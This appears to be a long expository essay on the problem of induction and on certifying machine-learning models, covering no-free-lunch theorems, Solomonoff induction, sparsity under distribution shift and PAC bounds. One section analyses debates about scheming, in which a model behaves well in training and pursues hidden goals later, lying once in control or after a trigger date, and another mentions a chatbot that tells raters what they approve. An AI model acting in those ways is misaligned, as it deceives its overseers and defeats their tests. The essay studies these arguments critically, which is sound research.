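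Ebtekar and colleagues use an imaginary infinite population to test whether evolution escapes this problem, since it produced good learners from ancestors that knew almost nothing. Each creature is born to compute a particular function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose output equals the input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began as an even mixture of all functions, the survivors are an even mixture of all functions that fit those three inputs, and only one in 19 of them will survive an unfamiliar input on the fourth day. Removing the creatures that failed has not made the survivors any better at new inputs.

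Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that simple functions were more common than complex ones among real organisms from the start, because molecules can more easily form the simple circuits that compute them. They prefer to start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that favours short computer programs. In either case, the learner's success depends on a bias it had before it learned anything. Past experience can still be excellent evidence, but only for someone who already assumes that the earlier problems are related to the next one.

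### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1996. It compares learning algorithms by their error on cases outside the training set. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that counting the training cases could mislead, because it would reward an algorithm for reproducing answers it had already seen. He averages the error outside the training set over all possible learning situations, weighting each equally. With two possible labels, every algorithm's average error is one half.

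Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with breakfast. On each of three mornings, somebody predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, using only what happened on earlier mornings. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and nasty breakfasts. Whether the person expects each breakfast to be like the last one or different from it, they will make no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. The same is true of all 128 possible methods of prediction.

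Wolpert concluded that, without assumptions about the target, standard methods have no more formal justification than their opposites. Developers often use cross-validation, which compares several methods on data not used to train them and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. By Wolpert's argument, anti-cross-validation, which picks the method with the most mistakes, is equally justified.

This depends on giving every situation equal weight, an assumption that critics attacked early on. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the seen cases carry no information about them, so all methods do equally badly. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that his critics had no formal grounds for preferring other weights, so they had to show that the real weights favoured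 their algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof was his, because he had given no reason to adopt equal weights or to suppose that learning situations have objective probabilities. They are right that his theorem does not show that cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are equally sensible in practice, and Wolpert himself denied that all algorithms do equally well in the real world.

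A weaker result, which needs no weights, is enough to rule out an unconditional certificate. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Hilary Putnam proved a version for sequences of zeros and ones in 1963. Given any computer program that predicts the next digit, we can build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, but another program can predict every digit correctly because a computer can generate the sequence. A certificate for the first program must therefore exclude this sequence, even if the sequence is unlikely.

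### Justifying a method relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorems misdescribe most learning methods. A method that takes only data must have an inductive bias built in. But many standard methods also take a model, such as a hypothesis class, which a person chooses for each problem. The method can then be general, and the person states the bias openly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning method can be justified relative to a model, meaning a class of candidate rules. One such method picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. If the class is not too complex and the cases are independent draws from one source, learning theorists can prove that with enough cases this rule will be nearly as good as the best in the class. A method that picks the rule with the most mistakes will end up near the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald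 conclude that calling the two methods equally justified is "an aberration".

This is a good defence of the methods, but it leaves the choice of model open. In the 19-input example, the method returns f if the developer gives it the straight lines and g if given the rival class of 361 rules. The method works correctly both times, yet one of the predictions for f(0) must be wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that justifying the conclusion also requires justifying the model, and that this soon leads out of machine learning and back to the original problem of induction.

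Their defence is also harder to apply to deep neural networks than to simple statistical models. A statistician who chooses straight lines can say what the choice rules out. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the distinction between method and model is much less clear for deep neural networks, whose success does not obviously come from a well-defined choice of model class. A developer may therefore have trouble stating the assumption on which a model-relative certificate would depend.

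### Norton and local facts

The philosopher John Norton rejects the search for a general rule of induction. In his view, facts about a particular subject justify inductions about it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but we cannot conclude that all wax melts at 91°C from a few samples that do. The two arguments have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is good. It is good because bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

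This would block Hume's argument where it assumes that every induction needs the same principle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume moved too quickly from "every induction needs some assumption" to "there is some assumption that every induction needs". If the assumptions differ, no single principle has to support itself. But each local fact needs its own justification. People learned that elements have uniform melting points by examining samples, and that induction relied on other facts, so a regress replaces the circle. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling than an enormous assumption about all of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, and they doubt that Norton can escape the regress.

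For certification, the local view has a practical advantage even if the regress never ends. It relies on specific facts that people can check, such as whether a sample is bismuth, whereas they can do very little to check whether nature is uniform. If a certificate lists these specific facts, other people know where to look for a mistake.

It is harder to find the right facts about a learned system. We can use our knowledge of animals to label a cat with a yellow corner pixel correctly, but not to predict the network's output. For that, we would need facts about which rules such networks learn, just as inductions about bismuth rely on the uniformity of elements. Marc Lange, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite as a dissenter from the local view, has argued from the history of science that people sometimes make inductions with very little background theory. We may have similarly little theory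 when we make predictions about a new type of AI system.

### Schurz and the best available predictor

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz argues that we should keep track of every available method of prediction and follow, or give most weight to, those that have done best. He calls this meta-induction, and claims that it is optimal because in the long run it does about as well as the best available method, whatever the world is like. His goal is to establish this optimality rather than to prove that induction will succeed.

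Ebtekar and colleagues state a bound for mixtures of predictors that shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose eight forecasters each give a probability of rain every day. We score each forecaster by adding up −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. We then average their forecasts, starting with a weight of one eighth each and using Bayes' rule to shift weight towards forecasters who do well. The combined forecast always gives the complete weather record at least one eighth of the probability that the best forecaster gave it. Its total score is therefore at most log₂ 8, or 3, worse than the best forecaster's, which is an average of at most 0.003 per day over a thousand days. The calculation makes no assumption about the weather, so it does not presuppose that the future resembles the past.

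Schurz then argues that, by meta-induction, we should use ordinary inductive methods now because they have been the most successful so far. He regards this as an argument from experience that avoids Hume's circle, because following the methods with the best record already has a mathematical justification.

Meta-induction gives us a good reason to use our best methods, but it cannot certify how well they will do, because even the best available forecaster may be bad. If the weather were completely random, the guarantee would still hold, but the combined forecast would be useless. The guarantee also covers only the total over many predictions, so the forecaster with the best record could still be badly wrong tomorrow. It helps little when one mistake would be a disaster, or when nobody finds out whether the predictions were right, since the method has to learn from the outcomes. It also requires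 predictions that can hedge between 0 and 1. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any method that must commit itself to 0 or 1 is wrong every time on some sequence, even though one of the two constant answers would be right at least half the time on that sequence.

### Reaching the truth without certifying it

Formal learning theory, which Putnam and E. Mark Gold began to develop in the 1960s, studies which questions a method can settle from an endless series of observations. One of its results is that a method may be certain to find the truth without anyone ever being able to tell that it has.

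If every raven eventually appears in the series, there is a method guaranteed to eventually settle on the correct answer to whether all ravens are black. The method is to answer "yes" until a non-black raven appears, and "no" from then on. If all ravens are black, this answer is right from the beginning; otherwise it is wrong until the first non-black raven appears and right afterwards.

However, the method can never certify that the answer is "yes", although it can certify "no" after a single white raven. Suppose a rule certifies "yes" after 10,000 black ravens. The same observations could occur in a world where the next raven is white, and there the certificate would be false. This applies to any number of ravens. A rule that never falsely certifies "yes" must therefore never certify it at all, even in a world where every raven is black and the method has been right all along.

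For some hypotheses, no method is guaranteed to reach certainty, whether the hypothesis is true or false. To decide whether exactly one raven is not black, a method can answer "no" at first, change to "yes" when a non-black raven appears, and change back to "no" if a second one does. It reaches the truth after changing its answer at most twice, but only the "no" that follows a second non-black raven is certain. Similarly, if the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that they are grue for some unknown date, a method can answer "green" until a blue emerald appears. It will be right in the end, but as long as the emeralds are green, it can't rule out that they are grue for a later date.

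The claim that a model never gives a dangerous answer has the same form as the claim about ravens. One dangerous answer refutes it, but safe answers prove it only if every input has been tried. Somebody could try every input if there were only 19. But there are 2^10,000 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, so a classifier can have a finite number of inputs that is still too large to test in full.

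A claim about an error rate is easier to certify because it can be true despite some mistakes. A tester checking the 3% certificate could stop after 10,000 images by accepting a small risk of being wrong, whereas the raven method has no such stopping point.

The guarantee that the raven method will eventually be right also depends on every raven being observed at some point. If the only white ravens live on an island that nobody visits, the method will answer "yes" forever and never be right. A tester whose images all come from the collection with red corners is in the same position.

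## Whether learners favour the right rule

Images with red corners cannot rule out the reversing rule, but a training method might still be very unlikely to produce it. The no-free-lunch theorems allow for this, because they show only that a learner's preference among the rules that fit must come from outside the data. Knowing which rules real learners prefer could therefore support a certificate, if anyone can know this before the model encounters a case where the rules disagree.

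### The case against testing

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, argues that nobody can know this about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He is a philosopher, and the article summarises a proof that he published in the journal *AI & Society*. By an "aligned" model he means one whose behaviour follows human values. His argument runs roughly as follows:

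1. Researchers find out what a model has learned by observing its outputs and its internal activity.
2. They can observe only a tiny fraction of the conditions that the model may meet. Some they cannot create at all. No model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so no test has explored how one would behave if it did.
3. For any aligned rule that fits the observations, endlessly many misaligned rules also fit them and differ only under conditions that nobody has observed.
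4. Observations that fit two rules equally well cannot show which of them the model learned.
5. Therefore no amount of testing or inspection can reliably show that a model learned an aligned rule.

One of his misaligned rules is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with any later date. The journal paper also concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

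The third premise is Goodman's riddle applied to a model, and it is hard to dispute. The first two are less secure. A language model gets its information about today's date from its input, so a tester can put a future date in the prompt and observe the response, although this fails if the model can detect that the date is fake. Developers can also read every number inside a finished model, and those numbers determine its output for every input. The full rule is therefore available, but it is difficult to work out what it implies.

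Arvan's conclusion is correct if "show" means ruling out every other possibility. But then it also applies to bread, bridges and honest friends, since a person who has never lied also fits the rule "tell the truth until 2030". Arvan suggests that we handle AI systems as we handle people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. However, expecting a deterrent to keep working also relies on induction. If his proof were a reason to give up on safety tests, it would also be a reason to give up on deterrents. We trust deterrents and friends because we know a lot about people, and we know much less about how models generalise. This gap in present knowledge is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that reliable safety tests are impossible.

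### From more rules to more probable

The claim that misalignment is more probable requires a further assumption about how likely a model is to learn each rule. Arvan writes that infinitely many aligned goals and infinitely many misaligned ones fit the same test data. Two infinite sets of goals have no definite ratio unless each goal is assigned a probability. These probabilities cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive numbers add up to more than 1, and infinitely many zeros add up to 0.

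Unequal weights can give any result. Suppose "always tell the truth" has a weight of 1/2, "lie from the end of the first year" has 1/4, "lie from the end of the second year" has 1/8, and so on. The infinitely many lying rules then have a total weight of 1/2. If the model is still telling the truth after the first five of those dates, the remaining lying rules have a total weight of 1/64. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the honest rule has risen from 50% to 32/33, or about 97%, even though infinitely many lying rules still fit.

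This calculation doesn't help with a rule such as "lie once you are in control". Years of honest behaviour before the system gains control don't count against that rule, so if it began with a tenth of the honest rule's weight, it still has a tenth. Testing can therefore make date rules improbable, but the probability of a rule whose trigger never occurs still depends on its initial weight.

A real model can learn only finitely many rules. Arvan puts the number of adjustable values in ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion, and if each takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2^28,000,000,000,000 possible settings. Finitely many rules can all be equally probable, but their actual probabilities depend on the training method. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on a few examples at a time.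 The probability of a rule is the share of training runs that would end with it, and nothing in the method makes that share equal for every rule.

### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

The same step from number to probability has caused a long dispute about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. The argument is that training rewards a non-schemer only if it has fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward by pretending. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

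Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parody about overfitting, in which a model fits its training cases but fails on new ones. Their example is a neural network that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^100,000,000 functions assign a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions correctly answer all 992 problems the network trained on, but nearly all of them are useless on other problems. Networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems, whereas if each function that fits the training problems were equally likely, the network would on average get only one new problem in 19,999 right.

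In an experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for doing badly on separate validation cases. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test cases, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had internal values close to that network's.

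The result refutes the idea that the number of rules determines which one training finds. It is weaker evidence against scheming, because a schemer, unlike an overfitted network, would pass an ordinary held-out test. Researchers have spent decades choosing designs and methods that do well on held-out tests, so it is unsurprising that those methods avoid overfitting. They have had no such feedback to steer them away from methods that find rules that misbehave only under conditions absent from every test.

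Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a "hazy" version of the argument more compelling. On this version, there seem to be many ways training could produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. They reply that this still relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. They add that a hazy argument for overfitting would be just as persuasive and just as wrong.

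A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the trouble with indifference using a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means:

| Method of drawing the chord | Probability that it is longer than a side |
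|---|---|
| Choose both endpoints at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a random radius, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

All three methods treat something evenly, but there is no single natural choice of what to treat evenly. The same is true of neural networks, where giving equal weight to every function differs from giving equal weight to every setting of the internal values. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible settings produce functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Picking settings at random until one fits the training data therefore tends to produce a relatively simple function, and experiments have found that such random searches generalise well.

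A commenter on the post about Bertrand's paradox objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of measuring the space, unless the measure included very specific information. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. He suggested that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. He agreed that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems.

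The commenter has a point, since human values are a specific target and a process with no connection to them would probably miss. But developers build in specific information through the training data and feedback. The dispute is about how strongly this information favours the intended rule over rules that do equally well in training, and counting the possible rules cannot settle that.

### When the favoured rule is the unwanted one

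A strong preference for some rules over others helps only if it favours the right ones. Carlsmith considers an argument that a preference for simplicity might favour schemers. A schemer can have any goal that gives it a reason to behave well in training, so training could give it a very simple one, whereas a non-schemer needs the goal its developers wanted.

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is too ambiguous to support this. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely rules short descriptions, then calling a rule simple only repeats that it is likely. They prefer to look at the biases researchers have found in real networks, such as a preference for functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. This bias disfavours scheming, because a schemer has to switch sharply from good behaviour to bad in response to subtle signs that it is no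 longer being tested.

This reply works well against the rule that reverses cats and dogs because of one pixel, and against rules that produce lies after midnight. It does not help with unwanted rules that involve no switch. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin in the test levels was going right, as it had in training, and going right may well be easier to learn than recognising a coin. Similarly, a chatbot that gives whatever answer its human raters would approve of follows the same rule when it tells the truth where the raters know it and when it gives false answers where they are mistaken.

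Belrose and Pope discuss a related puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but since the small black dots in its surroundings are usually flies, it might equally be snapping at black dots, and natural selection does not favour one over the other. They answer that selection only has to produce animals that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. That is a sensible account of frogs, but as a basis for certification it leaves out unlikely situations, which may be the ones a regulator is worried about.

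### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner with a precisely defined preference for simplicity. It treats every possible computer program as a candidate predictor. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The learner then combines the programs' predictions just as the eight rain forecasters' predictions were combined, except that there are infinitely many programs and their starting weights are unequal.

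Whatever the data, the learner's total score is at most L worse than that of any L-bit program. Over a million predictions, the learner therefore does at most 0.001 worse per prediction, on average, than a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to write.

Solomonoff induction seems to deal with "grue" easily. The program for "emeralds are grue" has to include the date and an instruction to switch. If this takes 20 extra bits, the grue rule starts with about a millionth of the weight of "emeralds are green".

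But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, the green rule would need the extra 20 bits. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translation program, so the choice of language changes the weights by at most a fixed factor. That factor can be as large as we like, however. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, for sequences of any given finite length, a suitable language can produce any probability distribution. Since every training set is finite, there is a language in which Solomonoff induction gives the reversing rule more weight. They conclude that "simplicity" can stand for any preference, because some code makes the preferred rules the shortest.

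### What the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but somebody with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command, and somebody who has memorised it needs only the title. They call everything a learner can consult its information vantage point, and write it as a string of bits, q. Their learner weights each program by its length, as before, but every program can also look things up in q. A programming language the learner already uses is part of q, so the choice of original language matters much less.

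In the 19-input example from the no-free-lunch theorems, a short program can settle on f(x) = x after observing only f(4) = 4. No accessible program could pick out the cubic rival g before seeing all three observations, because its code would have to contain equivalent information. This is a real difference between two rules that counting treated alike, but it depends on our vantage point.

Their main theorem compares this learner with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code, x the sequence that both are predicting, and S the total score, where lower is better. Then

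S(learner, x) − S(rival, x) ≤ I(p : x) + c.

Here I(p : x) is how much the learner's score on x would improve if it could read p in addition to q, and c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer. The bound holds because, if the learner could read p, one of the short programs in its mixture would run p, so the rival could beat it by no more than c. Any larger lead has to come from information about x that p contains and q lacks. For example, a rival whose code contains the next 100 results of a fair coin can win by about 100 bits. Random digits unrelated to x would give a rival no advantage.

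The theorem has the same limits as the guarantee for the rain forecasters: it only compares the learner with its rivals, and it covers only the total score. If emeralds turn blue on the date in the grue rule, a learner that gave this rule a millionth of the weight will be almost certain of the wrong colour. That one mistake worsens its score by about 20 bits, which is within the bound. Because the bound allows such a confident mistake, the theorem is little use for certifying how the learner will behave at the moment conditions change.

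Nobody can calculate I(p : x) before deployment, because x consists of outcomes that have not yet occurred. Nobody can run the learner either, because it would have to compute a weighted average over all programs, and no program can determine in general whether another program will ever produce its next output.

The theorem therefore applies to real systems only if they behave roughly like this ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that they do as preliminary. The result about narrow networks suggests a bias towards small circuits, but it is unknown whether this extends to short programs in general. Another result, which holds under certain assumptions, links the size of the internal values in one type of network to the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but it is unclear whether practical training keeps those values small. Other researchers have trained a network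 to imitate Solomonoff induction on data from random programs. The no-free-lunch count implies that the training data alone cannot explain the network's success on new inputs, so part of the explanation must be a bias the network had before training.

Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that learning works because real data and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues agree with the observation, but ask what that complexity is measured relative to, and point out that relying on past success leads back to the problem of induction. Their theorem gives a good reason to approximate the ideal learner as closely as possible, but it does not establish whether the corner pixel will reverse a particular network's answers.

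### Rules that depend on few features

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues applies to computable learners and is about changed conditions. It assumes that each input is a list of n features, such as the pixels of an image. A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k features. For example, if a patient's file has n = 100 entries, a rule that uses only age and temperature is 2-sparse.

Let f be the true rule, h the rule that the learner chooses, and A the set of all features that at least one of them uses. If both rules are k-sparse, A contains at most 2k features. The theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, any k-sparse rule h in the chosen class that fits all the training cases will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases from the training distribution, and also from any other distribution in which the features in A are distributed as they were in training. All the other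 features can change in any way. The number of independent training cases needed is of the order of

(d + k log n) / ε,

multiplied by a further factor, log(1/(δε)). The number d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the rules that are available once the k features have been chosen. It is the largest number of inputs that those rules can label in every possible way, so it measures how flexible they are.

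The proof has three steps:

1. The classical theorem about sample size covers the training distribution. It requires more cases the higher the dimension of the class.
2. The learner does not know in advance which k features to use. There are at most n^k ways to choose them, and allowing all of these raises the dimension of the class from d to at most 4d + 10k ln n.
3. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in deployment, the two rules disagree there exactly as often as in training.

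Searching through many features requires few extra cases because the sample size needed grows with the logarithm of n, the number of features. With 10,000 features and k = 20, the term k ln n is about 184, and doubling the number of features adds only about 14. The theorem establishes that a suitable constant exists for the sample size but does not give its value, so calculating an actual number of cases would take further work.

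For "grue", Aaronson and colleagues use two features, the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Green if it is an emerald" uses one feature, but the grue rule uses both, so a learner limited to one feature (k = 1) cannot choose it. The guarantee then holds after 2030 as long as emeralds and sapphires turn up in the same proportions as before, because the time is not in A.

In the red pixel example, the guarantee still applies after the corner turns yellow as long as h does not use the corner. If h does use it, the corner belongs to A, whose distribution has changed, so the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem does not show that a learner will avoid the corner. Limiting k excludes the reversing rule only if the limit is exactly the number of features the true rule needs. If the limit is 1,000 pixels when 999 would be enough, a rule can also use the corner, just as k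 = 2 would allow the grue rule in the emerald example.

The theorem also takes the list of features as given. Suppose the two features were instead the time and whether the stone is a "sapphald", meaning an emerald before 2030 or a sapphire afterwards. The grue rule would then use only one feature, and the green rule would need both. Aaronson and colleagues assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable for emeralds, but it rests on the same kind of prior preference that Goodman was asking about. They also extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, so that rotating the axes of the data makes no difference. However, the number of cases needed can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n, and the extension does not cover a redefinition like "sapphald", because no weighted sum can reproduce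 the way it mixes two features.

The distributions of the features in A can differ between training and deployment, as long as every event with a probability of at least ε in deployment had at least r times that probability in training, for some r above zero. The learner then needs a larger sample, with somewhat more than ten times as many cases when r = 0.1. If a combination of relevant features makes up more than a fraction ε of deployment but never occurred in training, r is zero and there is no guarantee.

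### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the connection between sparsity and changed conditions on American census data from 2024. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained on people in California and tested on people in Texas. They kept only people in the 30 occupations most common in California, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans. They encoded each person's record as 711 numbers, of which 287 came from the features researchers normally use for this task and the rest from extra features that might not be relevant.

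The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A penalty on large coefficients forced many of them to zero, and the researchers varied its strength over 17 settings, producing models that used from 8 to about 702 columns. They ran each setting five times with different random splits of the Californian data. Each score below is the average of two accuracies, one for people with incomes above $50,000 and one for people below, so both groups count equally.

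| Columns used, on average | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns have nearly the same held-out score in California, but in Texas the 702-column model is more than nine percentage points worse. This is underspecification, in which several models do about equally well on training and held-out tests but behave differently in use. A developer who picked the model with the best Californian score would have lost little accuracy in Texas, since that model used about 449 columns and still got 86.2% there.

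The researchers also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the two states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at about 100 columns, where the Texan score stopped improving. That fits the theorem's explanation that extra features do harm when they change. But sparsity may not account for the whole decline. The Texan score fell from 82.9% to 77.3% between 672 and 702 columns, and the penalty also became much weaker over that range, which let the coefficients on columns already in use grow. Some of the shift also came from how the researchers prepared the data, because they filled columns for categories that occurred only in California with zeros for Texas. They claim only an association between sparsity and performance in the new state.

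### Which conditions a developer can check

The experiment could not test the theorem itself because nobody knows which features determine income. A developer who wanted to use the theorem in a certificate would face the same problem.

| Condition | Can a developer check it before deployment? |
|---|---|
| The learned rule fits every training case | Yes, by running it |
| The learned rule uses at most k features | Yes for a logistic regression, from its coefficients; much harder for a neural network |
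| The training cases are independent draws from one source | Partly, from how people collected them |
| The true rule is in the class and uses at most k features | No, except from knowledge of the subject |
| The features used by the learned rule keep their joint distribution | Partly, from unlabelled inputs, if some are available from the place of use |
| The features used by the true rule keep theirs, jointly with those of the learned rule | No, because nobody observes which features these are |

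Even the features a developer can see are hard to compare properly. The theorem requires their joint distribution to match, and 20 two-valued features have more than a million combinations. Aaronson and colleagues measured each column separately in the census experiment, and note that this does not verify the theorem's condition. They also prove a version for noisy data like the census, where no rule fits perfectly. Its error bound includes an extra term, which is the lowest total error that any single rule in the class could achieve on training and deployment together. Calculating this term requires the correct answers from deployment.

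The unobserved features are less of an obstacle if people know enough about the subject to list every feature that could matter. The argument still holds if the list includes irrelevant features, provided that it includes all the features of the true rule and that everything on it keeps the same joint distribution. In photographs of cats and dogs, the colour of the top-left pixel does not make an animal a cat. A developer who can also show that the model ignores that pixel may leave it off the list, and the certificate will cover images with yellow corners. For income in Texas, or for what makes a chatbot's answer safe, nobody has a list that they could defend as complete.

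## Guarantees when new cases come from the same source

When the cases in use come from the same source as the labelled ones, every feature keeps its distribution, so a developer does not need a complete list of the relevant features. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) calls this in-distribution generalisation. If the cases are also drawn independently from that source, a developer can certify a good deal, and some of the proofs take only a few lines.

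### The margin on a held-out test

Suppose a finished model has an unknown expected error μ, and a tester runs it on n fresh labelled cases. The measured error m is the share that it gets wrong. The tester wants to know how often m will fall below μ by some margin ε or more, since the test then makes the model look too good. Hoeffding's inequality answers this, and the proof has three steps:

1. Let S = n(μ − m), the number of mistakes by which the test falls short of expectation. For any positive t, S reaches nε exactly when e^(tS) reaches e^(tnε). A positive quantity can reach k times its average with a probability of at most 1/k, so the probability we want is at most the average of e^(tS) divided by e^(tnε).
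2. Because the cases are independent, the average of e^(tS) is a product of n averages, one for each case. Hoeffding proved that each of these is at most e^(t²/8).
3. The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). Choosing t = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives

Pr[μ − m ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives ε = √(ln 20 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, ε is 0.0122, so the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 1.2 percentage points. The size and design of the model don't affect this margin. The margin shrinks slowly as test cases are added, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases.

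Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it is wider than necessary when mistakes are rare. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong, the inequality gives an upper limit of 2.2% on the error rate, but an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 1.2%.

The margin has to grow if the developer uses the test to choose a model, because the highest score among 1,000 models may be due to luck. The probability that at least one model looks better than it is by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities for each model (the union bound). Setting 1,000 × e^(−2nε²) to 0.05 gives a margin of 2.2 points for 10,000 cases. A million models would raise it only to 2.9 points. But all the models must exist before anyone looks at the results, so this does not cover a developer who keeps adjusting a model in response to its score.

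### Guarantees without a held-out set

The same reasoning works on the training cases if the hypothesis class is fixed before the data arrive. Suppose the class contains M rules, and the learner finds one that makes no mistakes on n training cases. A rule with an expected error above ε has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n of getting them all right, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such rule fits is at most M × e^(−εn). This is no more than δ if

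n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the bound for finite classes in the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately correct" means that the rule's error is at most ε, and "probably" means that this holds unless the sample is unrepresentative, which has probability at most δ.

In the earlier example with 19 inputs, the straight lines formed a class of 361 rules. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula requires 89 cases. The rival class containing the cubic rule g is the same size, so it also requires 89. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. If all 19 inputs are equally common, 89 random draws will almost certainly include nearly all of them, and a learner with the wrong class will find that none of its rules fit.

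Some classes are infinite, such as the straight lines that divide a plane into "yes" and "no" regions. Their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is 3, because lines can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways but cannot do this for any four points. The number of ways to label a large sample therefore stays fairly small. Kino Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, gives the bound in this form:

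expected error ≤ training error + √((8/n) × ln(4m(2n)/δ)).

Here m(2n) is the largest number of ways the class can label 2n cases. Lines can label 20,000 cases in at most about 400 million ways, out of 2^20,000 conceivable labellings. With 10,000 training cases and 95% confidence, the margin is about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a held-out test of the same size. The margin is larger because it has to hold for every line at once.

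For large neural networks, such bounds are usually vacuous, meaning that they allow an error of 100%. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 12 million adjustable values. At 16 bits each, these values have 2^192,000,000 possible settings, and the finite-class formula requires about 1.3 billion training images to guarantee an error of at most 10%. Researchers train such networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and get test errors below 5%.

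Sharper mathematics would not fully solve this, because the bounds cover every rule in the class that fits the training cases. Tom Goldstein's deliberately bad networks belonged to the same class as the good ones but did little better than guessing on test cases, so any bound that held for the whole class had to allow for an error rate of nearly one half.

### PAC-Bayes bounds and judges of chatbot answers

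The union bound divides the risk of a misleading sample equally among the rules. A developer can instead give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow h a share δP(h) of the risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The bound is still valid if the developer gives the most weight to the wrong rules, although it will be loose for the rule that training produces. It is therefore much safer than an argument that a model is probably good because good rules are simple.

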